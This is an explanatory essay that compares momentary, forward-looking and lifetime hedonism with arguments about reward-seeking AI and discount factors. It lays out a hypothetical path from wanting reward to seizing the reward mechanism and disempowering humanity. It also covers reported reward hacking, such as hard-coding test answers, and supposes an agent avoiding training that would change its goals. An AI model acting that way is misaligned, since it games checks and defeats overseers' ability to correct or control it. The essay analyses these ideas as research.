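# Momentary, forward-looking and lifetime hedonism, and which of them arguments about reward-seeking AI need

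## What do hedonism and reward-seeking AI have to do with each other?

Hedonism is a family of theories about pleasure and pain. *Psychological hedonism* is the claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. *Ethical hedonism* is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A person can accept either without the other. For example, someone might think that only pleasure makes a life go well, but that people ultimately want other things too. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) held both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that he asserted them together in the opening of a book that begins "Nature has placed mankind under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure".

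Writing about AI risk includes a claim with the same structure as psychological hedonism. Developers train many AI systems by assigning numbers, called *reward*, to what the systems do. Some researchers expect this training to produce systems that want reward in the way that psychological hedonists think people want pleasure. A system that has reward itself as a goal is a *reward-seeker*. The comparison concerns only the structure of motivation. It doesn't involve ethical hedonism or assume that reward feels like anything to a machine.

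Psychological hedonists accept that people want food, fame or knowledge, but claim that every basic desire is for one's own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a desire basic if a person has it independently of any thought about what else its object might bring about. For the hedonist, people want fame only because they think it will or might be pleasant. A reward-seeker that writes good code would likewise write it because good code scores well.

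The strong form of psychological hedonism has very little support, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, which gives the counterexample of a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his comrades. Hedonists can reinterpret such cases, and might say that the soldier wanted the half-second of glory. But a theory that can reinterpret every choice this way is very hard to test, and the same difficulty arises with machines, where one piece of behaviour can fit several motives. The unpopularity of psychological hedonism is little reassurance about AI, because the theory is a claim about everybody, while the worry about reward-seeking AI requires only that some systems seek reward.

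### How reward trains a system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, score and adjustment. Suppose a cleaning robot's trainer presses a button whenever a piece of litter goes into the bin. Each press sends a 1 to the training program, which records a 0 at every other moment. At first the robot moves more or less at random. When a series of movements happens to end with a can in the bin, the program adjusts the robot's control software to make those movements more likely in similar situations. After enough rounds, the robot clears the floor.

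An *episode* is a unit of behaviour that shares reward in training, such as one game, one coding task or one sweep of the room. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a post from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, defines episodes by shared reward rather than by what looks like a single session. If developers reward a model for doing a job and separately for checking that job for mistakes, the checking is a separate episode.

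Many useful actions bring no reward when the system performs them. The robot has to cross the room and pick up the can before it can drop the can in the bin, and only the drop brings a reward of 1. Training therefore credits each action with its *return*, the sum of the rewards from that point on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by the *discount factor*, a number γ from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, dropping the can has a return of 1, picking it up has 0.9, and crossing the room has 0.81, so training strengthens all three actions. With γ at 0, the drop still has a return of 1 but the earlier actions have 0, so reward does not train the robot to cross the room.

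The trainer has to decide how far into the future reward counts in the training calculation. That choice doesn't determine whether the resulting robot cares about the same period, or whether it cares about reward at all.

### The argument from reward to takeover

The worry about reward-seekers needs two more terms. *Wireheading* means getting reward by taking control of the signal, or of the process that assigns it, without doing the intended task. The word alludes to running a wire into the pleasure centres of a brain. The robot would be wireheading if it got hold of the button, held it down and left the litter where it lay. *Takeover* means AI systems disempowering humanity. The argument then runs:

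1. Developers train the system on reward, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it.
2. So a capable system comes to want reward.
3. Because it is capable, it works out that its reward comes from some mechanism (a button, a program, a human rater) and that control of the mechanism would bring more reward than doing the task.
4. So it will seize control of its reward.
5. People would try to take the mechanism back, so it will disempower them in order to keep it.

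Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that AI agents are trained to maximise reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says modern AI agents are usually trained to maximise the expected sum of discounted future rewards, and treats this training as a setting in which agents with unintended goals can emerge. A quick reader could mistake this description of the training for the second step, the claim that the system itself pursues reward.

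Suppose an AI does want reward. That leaves open whether it cares only about reward now or also about reward at other times, and the same question arises for people who want pleasure. In everyday speech, a hedonist is someone who grabs pleasure and gives no thought to tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this folk hedonism and counts "a reckless lack of foresight" among its ingredients. Bentham's hedonist also counts future pleasures. Before an exam, the folk hedonist goes out for the evening, while Bentham's hedonist studies because passing will bring pleasure later. Both want pleasure, but they differ in *time scope*, the stretch of time whose pleasure or reward an agent counts when it chooses. A hedonist may want pleasure at this moment, from now on, or over a whole life.

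Now suppose the trainer's button is in a locked office, and the robot would need an hour to break in, during which it would collect no litter and earn no reward. A robot that cares only about the reward of the present step seems to have no motive to start on the lock. A robot that counts reward until the end of its shift has a motive if enough of the shift remains. If it counts all the reward it will ever receive, the lost hour matters little, and it also has reason to think about who might take the button away next week. An argument that a robot that wants reward will seize it therefore has to specify the period over which the robot counts reward. This matters even more for an argument that the robot will seek to take over, because disempowering humanity is likely to take longer than breaking into an office.

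### Training by reward and wanting reward

The second step is also a problem, because reward can shape a system throughout training without the system ever aiming at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. The agent was trained entirely by reward, but its goal, if it had one, was neither reward nor the coin.

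Philosophers of hedonism have noticed the same gap. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, distinguishes inferential hedonism from reinforcement hedonism. On *inferential hedonism*, a parent wants a sick child to recover because the parent believes that the recovery will bring the parent pleasure. *Reinforcement hedonism* allows that the parent simply wants the child to recover, without any such calculation, but holds that the desire would fade if neither the recovery nor the thought of it ever brought the parent pleasure. Garson rejects the first theory and accepts the second, and sees no conflict because the first is about what a desire is for and the second is about what sustains it. A reward-seeking AI corresponds to the inferential hedonist, but reinforcement learning on its own guarantees only something like reinforcement hedonism.

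The main argument against assuming that AI trained on reward will seek reward comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner (alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend). In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He denies that reinforcement learning will, in general, produce such agents. He bases this on how reward changes an agent's thinking. When someone goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys the first bite, the brain's learning process strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that seeing friends would be fun, that the shop is close, and that a slice within reach belongs in the mouth. A thought about reward is strengthened only if it helped lead to the bite. Turner grants that a person who kept thinking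 about how rewarding the pizza would be could end up caring about reward for its own sake, but he regards this as one possible course of development among many, not the default.

Turner then imagines a robot much like the one above that finds out what the button does. Pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it again. But training has so far strengthened its thoughts about litter, and from that point of view the button is a hazard, because a robot that took to pressing it would stop putting litter away. A robot clever enough to foresee this would leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped prompt the essay, remarks in it that the robot might well want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the robot's aims. Turner's argument, if it works, shows that the robot wouldn't seize the button out of a wish for reward, but the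 robot could still have other reasons to seize it.

Training selects for systems that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such systems need not want reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who want many other things. He adds that if litter in the bin and reward always go together, selection equally favours a robot that wants litter in the bin and one that wants reward. Some theorems guarantee convergence on reward-maximising behaviour, but he thinks their conditions fail in the real world, because a general-purpose agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and no sensible agent explores like that. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, a common class of algorithms that adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the world.

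Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, challenged the point about selection in the comments beneath Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. Turner's answer about litter holds only if reward always matches success at the task, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. He is right, because human raters make mistakes and automatic tests have gaps, and in those cases a system that aims for a high score will outscore one that tries to do the task. But his reply doesn't establish that training will always produce such a system. Steven Byrnes, in the same thread, described an agent that comes to want to complete the task early in training, becomes capable enough to predict how further training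 would change it, and avoids the experiences that would do so. He proposed softening Turner's thesis to say that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. That version is hard to fault, and it leaves the second step of the argument as a possibility that needs evidence for each system.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. In his follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he withdraws one of his earlier arguments, that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, when a system does not yet know what reward is. Language models learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have the concept of reward, and thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

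Turner keeps the main conclusion, though. Recent models often cheat, for instance by writing a test's expected answers straight into a program, and many readers took this as proof that the models were after reward. He counts it as finding a solution the developers did not intend, which a system can do without caring about reward. He also concedes that nobody has a reliable test for why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce identical behaviour. This is the hedonist's retelling problem again, and it weakens his reading of the cheating as much as his opponents'.

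Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tried to build such a test by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. In the OpenAI model they studied, behaviour followed these beliefs more as reinforcement learning went on. Their definition of reward-seeking includes systems that please the grader in order to protect some other goal, so the result does not fully address Turner's claim, which is about wanting reward for its own sake. The definition also doesn't specify how much future reward such a system counts. From here on, the question is what follows if a system does seek reward, and nearly every answer depends on how much future reward it counts.

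## Over what stretch of time can a hedonist want pleasure?

A *momentary hedonist* wants only pleasure in the present moment. A *forward-looking hedonist* wants expected pleasure from now on, and may count later pleasure for less than earlier pleasure. A *lifetime hedonist* wants the largest total of pleasure over a whole life, with every moment counting equally.

In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving* (1941), the psychologist Karl Duncker describes a boy who would stick one leg out of bed on a cold night because he liked the feeling of it getting warm again. A momentary hedonist would keep the leg under the blankets, because putting it out makes it cold now. A forward-looking hedonist or a lifetime hedonist would put it out if they expected the pleasure of warming it to make up for the cold. The last two disagree about other things, such as how much to give up for a pleasure thirty years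 away and how to feel about a pain that is already over.

### The Cyrenaics and the pleasure of the moment

The Cyrenaics were a Greek school of philosophers named after Cyrene, a colony in North Africa. Their founder, Aristippus (c. 435–356 BC), was a follower of Socrates, and his grandson, also called Aristippus, worked out much of the theory. None of their writings survive, so historians depend on later and sometimes hostile reports. The fullest is in *Vitae philosophorum* by the third-century writer Diogenes Laertius, which R. D. Hicks translated in 1925.

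Diogenes reports that the Cyrenaics distinguished happiness from the end, meaning whatever people seek for its own sake. They held that the end is particular pleasure, such as that of drinking this cup of wine. Happiness is the sum of all the particular pleasures in a life, past and future, and people want it only for the sake of those pleasures. Nearly every other Greek thinker took happiness to be the highest good and argued about what it consisted in. The Cyrenaics had little interest in the future. Athenaeus writes that Aristippus thought past and expected enjoyments were nothing to him, because the past ones no longer existed and the future ones did not exist yet and were unclear.

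Tim O'Keefe (2002) points out in *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern* that hedonism alone doesn't lead people to ignore the future. If pleasure is good and happiness is the sum of a person's pleasures, it is natural to want as much pleasure as possible over a whole life. Someone who spends all their money on a trip to Las Vegas, for example, will probably end up poor, hungry and ill. The Cyrenaics must have had some further reason for ignoring the future, and O'Keefe offers two reconstructions of it.

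On what he calls the conservative interpretation, the Cyrenaics thought that a pleasant life was worth having but that planning for one was self-defeating. Planning means putting up with pain and worry now for the sake of later pleasures, and they thought a person would get more pleasure overall by enjoying whatever is at hand. A Cyrenaic of this kind behaves like a momentary hedonist but is a lifetime hedonist with an unusual belief about how to get the most pleasure. Similarly, someone might follow a rule of never thinking about sleep in bed because they want to sleep well. If a friend proved to this Cyrenaic that saving a tenth of their income would bring more pleasure over a lifetime, the Cyrenaic would have a reason to start saving.

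The belief has some support. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, observes that people who think only of their own happiness tend to be less happy. For example, they miss the pleasures of kindness, which come only to those who really want other people to be happy. Sidgwick concludes that a hedonist should not always make pleasure the conscious aim. But his observation counts as much against pursuing immediate pleasure as against planning for next year's, so it doesn't justify the Cyrenaic rule. O'Keefe finds the rule implausible because people can often estimate what their actions will lead to. He adds that the Cyrenaics may have had more reason than most to adopt it, since they doubted that anyone could know the nature of things in the outside world.

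On O'Keefe's radical interpretation, what is good for a person at a given time depends on what they desire at that time, and people desire particular pleasures, such as this drink now. When the desire changes, the good changes too, and there is no overall good for the whole of life. The Annicereans, a later branch of the school, held that life as a whole has no definite aim, but that each action has its own, the pleasure that results from it.

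This view doesn't by itself make anyone short-sighted. A person who cares now about being comfortable in old age has a reason now to save. O'Keefe therefore adds a psychological claim, which he thinks the Cyrenaics also made, that people care far less about distant pleasures and pains than about near ones. O'Keefe says his own father worried less about the cancer that smoking might give him in ten years than about the corns on his feet. A radical Cyrenaic could accept the argument for saving and still go on spending, because they don't want the larger, later pleasure. Of O'Keefe's two Cyrenaics, only the radical one is a momentary hedonist.

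O'Keefe prefers the radical interpretation, mainly because of the Annicerean text and the Cyrenaics' insistence on *particular* pleasure, but he thinks the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Some of it points the other way. He notes in a later encyclopedia article, *Cyrenaics* (O'Keefe 2021), that the school also recommended anticipating future evils to soften the distress when they arrived, and that Aristippus recommended getting an education. If so, "live in the moment" may have been a rule of thumb.

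Another explanation, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cyrenaics*, is that the self does not last. If the person who wakes up with a hangover tomorrow is not me, wanting pleasure for myself gives me no reason to stop drinking tonight. An egoistic hedonist whose self lasted only a moment would therefore be a momentary hedonist. O'Keefe rejects this as an account of the Cyrenaics. They defined happiness as the sum of a person's pleasures over time, which assumes that a person lasts, and no ancient source reports that they denied this. Their hostile critics would probably have reported so strange a doctrine.

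The present also has to last a little while, because every action takes some time to have an effect. A hedonist who cared only about the pleasure of this exact instant would have no reason to do anything. O'Keefe remarks that even reaching for a glass of water is a bet on the next few seconds, and he suggests that the Cyrenaic present must be at least as long as what the psychologist William James called the specious present, the short stretch that people experience as now.

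### Bentham and the pull of the near

Bentham's method for valuing a pleasure considers its certainty and nearness, along with such things as its intensity and duration. In *Rationality and Time*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses what Bentham could have meant by including nearness. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had suggested that it might be a loose reminder that nearer pleasures are usually more certain. Parfit objects that this would make it redundant, because Bentham had already told his readers to consider certainty. Taken strictly, Bentham's method tells people to prefer nearer pleasures just because they are nearer. Lewis called this attitude fractional prudence and thought it so plainly irrational that it was not worth discussing.

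A hedonist may give future pleasure less weight because it is uncertain or because it is distant, and the two reasons can lead to different choices. Suppose a person can have 7 units of pleasure today for sure, or an 80 per cent chance of 10 units in a year. The expected pleasure next year is 8 units, so someone who discounts only for uncertainty will wait. Someone who also halves the value of any pleasure a year away will count it as 4 and take the 7 now. Both are forward-looking hedonists, because both count only expected pleasure from now on, but only the second has what Parfit calls the *bias towards the near*.

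Parfit thinks the bias is common. In his example, he decides five minutes ahead to rip a sticking plaster off his leg, because a moment's agony is better than easing it off hair by hair, but when the time comes he changes his mind. He explains this by saying that people's concern falls away steeply over the immediate future and more gently after that. Five minutes ahead, he compares the two pains fairly because both are some way off. When the agony is imminent, he gives it much more weight than the discomfort that would be spread over a longer time. A hedonist who discounted every minute of delay at the same rate, as the discount factor γ does in reinforcement learning, wouldn't reverse plans like this, because the relative weight of the two pains would stay the same as they approached. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described the same experience over a longer period, resolving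 a year ahead to choose the greater good and then finding it hard to keep the resolution.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour how strong this bias is. Parfit imagines a painful course of treatment that will be only half as painful if he waits a year for new equipment. If he also cares half as much about anything a year away, the postponed treatment should trouble him a quarter as much as treatment now. He may still choose to have it now, at twice the pain, to avoid a year of dreading it. An onlooker might wrongly conclude that he had no bias towards the near. An onlooker could make the same mistake about Parfit at ten, when he decided that he would always eat the marzipan last.

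### Pleasure over a whole life

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates describes an art of measuring pleasures and pains that gives them the same weight whenever they occur. Nearer pleasures seem larger, just as nearer objects do, and the art corrects this illusion. O'Keefe calls this position prudent hedonism and stresses that Socrates values a coherent life plan only for the extra pleasure it brings. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held this hedonism himself or borrowed it for the sake of argument.

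In the comparison with eyesight, a short-sighted man who takes the nearer, smaller pleasure wants the larger one but has misjudged which that is, so he would choose differently if he measured again. Parfit imagines a man called Proximus who knows all the facts, thinks clearly, and still prefers the near pleasure to a later one he knows is larger. Both men would make the same choice at first, but only the man who misjudged is a lifetime hedonist.

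Epicurus (341–270 BC) also held that pleasure was the end, but he thought people want their lives as a whole to be pleasant. He would give up a pleasure if it was going to cause greater pain later. He also believed that remembering past pleasures and expecting future ones were themselves very pleasant, so for him careful planning brought pleasure beforehand as well as later. Diogenes reports that the Cyrenaics denied this. They thought a pleasure was pleasant only while it was happening, which explains much of the difference in how the two schools treated the future. Epicurus is a less clear case of lifetime hedonism than Socrates in the *Protagoras*, because someone who gives up a smaller pleasure to avoid a larger pain may still value the future at less than the present.

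Sidgwick is the clearest case of lifetime hedonism. He thought it self-evident that people should have equal concern for all parts of their conscious life, and put the principle as "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, and accepted that a week ten years from now might matter more than this week if by then they will have more means of being happy or a greater capacity for it. The principle rules out only preferring one moment to another because it comes earlier or later.

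Sidgwick added that this principle applies equally to someone who thinks that a good life consists of knowledge or virtue, and that he could see no logical connection between it and the claim that pleasure is the only ultimate good. What a person wants is therefore a separate question from the stretch of time over which they want it.

A lifetime hedonist also adds up the moments, and some philosophers reject that step. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Ben Bramble uses "additivism" for the view that how well a life goes is simply the sum of how well it goes at each moment. David Velleman asks readers to compare two lives with the same total, one that starts in misery and ends in contentment and one that runs the other way. Many people judge that the improving life is better. Velleman and Bramble are writing about how well a life goes for the person who lives it, not what that person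 wants, but someone could want an improving life instead of the largest total.

### Wanting pleasure now and being moved by a pleasant thought

People always choose in the present, and the thought of what they choose usually appeals to them at the time, but this does not show that everyone is a momentary hedonist. Richard Brandt (1967), in an encyclopedia article on hedonism, explains why by separating two theories that people often confuse.

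According to the "goal is pleasure" theory, a person prefers one state of affairs to another if and only if they think it will be more pleasant, or less unpleasant, for themselves. According to the "motivation by pleasant thoughts" theory, a person prefers A to B if and only if the *thought* of A, together with its expected consequences, is more attractive or less repugnant than the thought of B. Brandt illustrates the difference with a politician who wants to look good in the history books that will appear after his death. The "goal is pleasure" theory has trouble explaining why he cares, because he can't expect to enjoy the books. The "pleasant thoughts" theory requires only that the thought of them attract him today, which it may well do.

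This second theory puts no limit on what people want, because people can find almost anything attractive to think about, including a cathedral that will take two centuries to finish or the health of grandchildren they will never meet. The pleasant thought occurs now, but it can be about any time and need not be about pleasure. Even if the theory is true, it doesn't support momentary hedonism or any other hedonism about goals. Brandt suspects that the theory may be true merely by definition for preferences, since one way to find out what people prefer is to ask which idea appeals to them more. For actions, the theory makes a real claim, which might be false if people sometimes simply make up their minds.

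Brandt gives a test for telling the theories apart in ordinary speech. Someone who says "I am unhappy with the idea of dropping my friendship with X" is describing how a thought affects them now. If they said they were keeping up the friendship because they expected to be less happy without it, most people would conclude that they didn't care about X. Duncker draws a similar contrast. A man who drinks wine for its taste wants the experience, and the wine is a means to it. A man who fights for a good cause and rejoices when it wins is not using the victory as a means to joy, however pleasant the joy is.

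Present pleasure can affect action in another way without being its goal. Duncker mentions the psychologist William McDougall, who held that pleasant feeling helps to sustain whatever activity produces it. McDougall called this "Hedonism of the present", but it is a claim about what keeps people going, just as the theory that past pleasures shape present wants is a claim about where wants come from. Neither is about what people are trying to get. Similarly, an AI system that carries out whichever plan it currently rates highest need not have a high rating as its goal, though the two are easy to confuse.

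### Parfit's hospital

Parfit's best-known case about pain and time, which he also uses in *Reasons and Persons*, separates forward-looking from lifetime hedonism. You wake up in a hospital, where you have come for a perfectly safe but very painful operation. You can't have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs your cooperation. Afterwards, the staff give patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. You ask the nurse whether you have had your operation, but she has the records of two patients and doesn't remember which one you are. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday. The other will have a one-hour operation later today.

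While the nurse goes to check, Parfit would hope to be the patient who has already suffered for ten hours, not the one who still has an hour of agony to come, and he thinks most people would hope the same. A lifetime hedonist would have to hope to be the other patient, because a life with one hour of agony contains less pain than a life with ten. A forward-looking hedonist would agree with Parfit, because the patient who suffered for ten hours has no pain to come. A momentary hedonist is in no pain now in either case, and cares at most about which news would feel better to hear.

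Parfit's second version leaves out the drug, which some readers may suspect explains the preference for pain to be in the past, perhaps because forgotten pain seems less real. You remember a long period of suffering yesterday, but not how long it lasted. Either you suffered for five hours and it is over, or you suffered for two hours and have another hour to come. Parfit would still prefer the first, even though it involves two more hours of suffering in total.

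These hopes rarely affect what anyone does. Past pain can't be changed, so it adds the same amount to the lifetime total of every option. The option with the least pain to come therefore also has the smallest lifetime total. If you could choose on Monday between ten hours of surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, a forward-looking hedonist and a lifetime hedonist would both choose the one hour. On Wednesday the forward-looking hedonist might be delighted to learn that the hospital had mistakenly performed the ten-hour operation on Tuesday, while the lifetime hedonist would be horrified, but by then neither would have a choice left to make.

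A forward-looking hedonist who gives less weight to later pleasure chooses differently from a lifetime hedonist. Someone strongly biased towards the near future will borrow, smoke and put off the dentist when a lifetime hedonist would not. This is the difference between the two that matters most often in practice.

They can also choose differently when they are uncertain about the past and dislike risk. The philosopher Tom Dougherty has shown this with a variation on Parfit's hospital. Suppose a coin toss will decide your treatment and nobody will tell you the result. If the coin lands heads, you will have four hours of surgery on Tuesday, which you will forget, and one hour on Thursday. If it lands tails, you will have nothing on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. You are cautious enough to accept slightly more pain on average to make the worst outcome less bad.

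On Monday, you know that if a coin lands heads you will have four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and that if it lands tails you will have three hours on Thursday. A doctor offers you a pill that will shorten Thursday's operation by 29 minutes if the coin lands heads and lengthen it by 30 minutes if it lands tails. Heads is the worse outcome, so you take the pill. On Wednesday you still don't know how the coin landed. You have 31 minutes of pain left if it was heads and three and a half hours if it was tails, so tails is now the worse outcome, at least if you no longer count Tuesday's pain. The doctor offers a second pill that will shorten Thursday's operation by 29 minutes if the coin landed tails and lengthen it by 30 minutes if it landed heads, and you take that too. Either way, you will suffer one minute more than if you had refused both pills.

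A lifetime hedonist who is just as cautious would take the first pill and refuse the second. They still count Tuesday's four hours of pain, so on Wednesday heads remains the worse outcome, with a total of four hours and 31 minutes against three and a half hours for tails. The forward-looking patient loses only a minute, and could avoid that by refusing the first pill if they foresaw the second offer, or by caring less about risk. The case shows that the past can affect a lifetime hedonist's choices but not a forward-looking hedonist's, though it doesn't show that forward-looking hedonists will often lose out.

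### Is a limit in time arbitrary?

Some of the writers discussed so far describe what people want, others recommend what people should want, and the two are easy to confuse. Bentham and the Cyrenaics did both. The Cyrenaics argued that pleasure is the end because people are instinctively attracted to it from their youth, and O'Keefe notes that this goes from what people seek to what is worth seeking. Brandt examines theories of motivation and concludes that they do not support the claim that only pleasure is worth having. Socrates in the *Protagoras*, Epicurus and Sidgwick recommend taking a long view, which implies that not everybody already does. Hume and Parfit describe people as mostly forward-looking, with a bias towards the near.

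Sidgwick bases his recommendation on the idea that a limit in time is arbitrary. A pain next year will hurt as much when it comes as it would today, so its date seems to be no reason to care about it less. Parfit calls this an excellent argument and by far the best objection to the bias towards the near. The objection would apply even more strongly to a momentary hedonist, who gives next year's pain no weight at all.

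But Parfit denies that an egoist can use this objection to momentary hedonism. The Self-interest Theory says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves. Suppose a defender of this theory tells Proximus that the timing of a pain doesn't affect how bad it is. Proximus can reply that it doesn't matter who feels the pain either, yet the defender cares more about their own pain than a stranger's. If it is arbitrary to limit concern to the near future, it seems just as arbitrary to limit it to oneself. A lifetime hedonist wants pleasure at all times but only for one person, so the objection applies to lifetime hedonism too.

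The defender might answer that my pain next year will still be mine, whereas a stranger's pain won't hurt me. Parfit accepts this, but thinks it shows only that time and personal identity differ. The defender still needs a reason to think that the difference between people matters and the difference between times doesn't. Parfit allows that there may be such a reason, so his argument doesn't prove that a bias towards the near is rational.

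Sidgwick had already seen the parallel. He reasoned from the good of single moments to the good of a whole life, and in the same way from the good of single people to the good of everyone, and concluded that he was bound to aim at good generally. But he thought it just as reasonable for people to take their own happiness as their ultimate end. He called this conflict the dualism of the practical reason and regarded the relation between the two principles as the most profound problem in ethics.

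The hospital case raises a further problem for the Self-interest Theory. Most people don't think it irrational to prefer ten hours of pain yesterday to one hour today. If they are right, the timing of a pain can matter, and the theory's defenders can't dismiss Proximus merely by saying that it never does. Defenders might say that people care less about past pain because they can't do anything about it. Parfit answers with a prisoner who knows that he will be tortured later today and can't stop it. The prisoner doesn't regard the torture as if it were already over, and he will be greatly relieved when it is. Defenders can still say that an attitude may be justified in general without fitting every case. Dougherty's pill case also gives them some help, because the patient who ignores past pain is certain to end up with more pain, and they can object to this without calling any limit arbitrary.

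Showing that a time limit on the pleasure people want is arbitrary would not show that they have no such limit. Hume called his preference for what is near a "natural infirmity" that he might very much regret, but he still found it hard to keep to his resolutions.

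## What does each kind of hedonism look like in a reward-seeking agent?

Reward is a number that arrives at definite steps, so a formula can express what a reward-seeker wants. Let r(t) be the reward that follows the agent's present action, r(t+1) the reward that follows its next action, and so on. Momentary, forward-looking and lifetime hedonists differ in which of these rewards they count and how much weight they give each.

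Developers use some of the same formulas in training, but here they describe what an agent wants.

### Five objectives

A momentary hedonist wants only the reward of the present step:

r(t)

If the cleaning robot had this objective, it would drop a can it already held over the bin, but it would have no reason to cross the room to fetch one. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that an agent that takes the largest next reward will often end up with a smaller total. *The Pleasure of Presence* quotes Athenaeus, who reports that Aristippus thought pleasure occupies a single unit of time. For an AI system, the designers choose the unit, or step. It may be a word of text, an arm movement or an hour's work, so a system that pursues only the present step's reward isn't always as limited as the robot.

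A forward-looking hedonist wants the discounted return:

G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + ...

With γ at 0, every term after r(t) vanishes and this becomes the momentary objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ near 0 short-sighted and says that one with γ near 1 values future rewards more strongly. But a higher γ doesn't always make an agent more willing to wait. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the best choice switches twice as γ rises. It also switches twice if an agent can either take 10 units of reward now, or get nothing now, gain 40 at the next step and lose 35 at the step after that. With γ at 0.2, the agent takes the 10. With γ at 0.5, it waits for the 40, because discounting shrinks the later loss more than the gain, making the second option worth 11.25. With γ at 1, that option is worth only 5, so the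 agent takes the 10 again. Similarly, a short-sighted person might stay at home on a Friday night because they can't be bothered to go out, and a far-sighted one because they are thinking of the hangover.

An agent may instead want the undiscounted sum over an episode whose last step is T:

r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)

Every reward up to step T counts in full, and later rewards don't count. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that their total needs no discount factor, because a finite number of rewards always has a finite sum, and that omitting the discount avoids a bias towards short-term rewards.

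If the agent wants the undiscounted sum of everything it will ever receive, the same series simply carries on:

r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + ...

This is the closest match to lifetime hedonism, but it isn't exact. A lifetime hedonist has what Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, calls temporally neutral preferences, and cares equally about past and future pleasures, whereas the formula leaves out everything before the present. This omission doesn't change what the agent chooses. Past pain affected choices in Dougherty's pill case only because the patient disliked risk, and an agent that wants the highest *expected* total is indifferent to risk.

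The remaining objective is the long-run average, the limit as n grows of

[r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(t+n−1)] / n

An agent with this objective aims for a high rate of reward for the rest of time. None of the ancient or modern hedonists described so far had quite this aim, but it becomes useful when the total would have to be summed over an endless future.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

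A discount factor gives later rewards less weight but never cuts them off completely. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away still counts, at less than 1 per cent of its size. We can summarise how far ahead such an agent effectively looks in one number. Suppose the agent receives 1 at every step for ever. Its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + ..., and everything after the first term equals γS. So S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). An agent with no discount would collect the same total in 1/(1−γ) steps, and this number is the *effective horizon*. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

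The effective horizon is a rough guide. With γ at 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still carry 37 per cent of the total weight. Some writers therefore define the horizon by the share of the weight it contains. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the number of steps that contain half the weight, which is 69 for the same γ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose the share, and a share of 95 per cent gives a horizon of 299 steps. On any of these definitions, an agent with a constant γ has the same horizon at step 1,000,000 as at step 1.

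The same number comes up for an agent that does not discount but might stop existing. Suppose the agent has a probability of 1−γ of ceasing to exist after each step. It receives a reward k steps away only if it survives k times in a row, which has probability γᵏ. Its expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted return term by term, and its expected lifetime is 1/(1−γ) steps. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this as a philosophical justification for discounting, and *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces the observation to a 1970 book.

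It is hard to tell a forward-looking hedonist from a lifetime hedonist by watching their behaviour. A forward-looking hedonist that gives less weight to later reward because it is later, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, makes the same choices as a lifetime hedonist that weighs every moment equally and expects a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step. If both learned that the danger had passed, the lifetime hedonist would start planning much further ahead, while the forward-looking hedonist would go on as before.

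### Totals that never end

An undiscounted sum of all rewards can fail to rank agents whose rewards never stop. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite total, and so does one that earns 1 at every tenth step, though anyone would rather be the first agent.

One solution is to keep the undiscounted sum but restrict the circumstances in which it applies. Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent with no discount if its expected future reward eventually shrinks towards zero, which keeps the total finite. They mention earlier work that favours this approach because the environment itself can contain any reason for preferring early rewards, such as the risk of waiting. However, the theory then no longer covers an agent that could collect reward steadily for ever.

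The long-run average avoids this difficulty, since it is 1 for one agent above and 0.1 for the other. But it is unaffected by any finite stretch of time. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 at every step has the same long-run average as an agent that earns 1 from the start. A lifetime hedonist would count the missing million as a large loss, while an agent that wants only a high average would not count it at all. The two would also disagree when they can affect how long they go on, because extra steps can add to a sum without raising an average.

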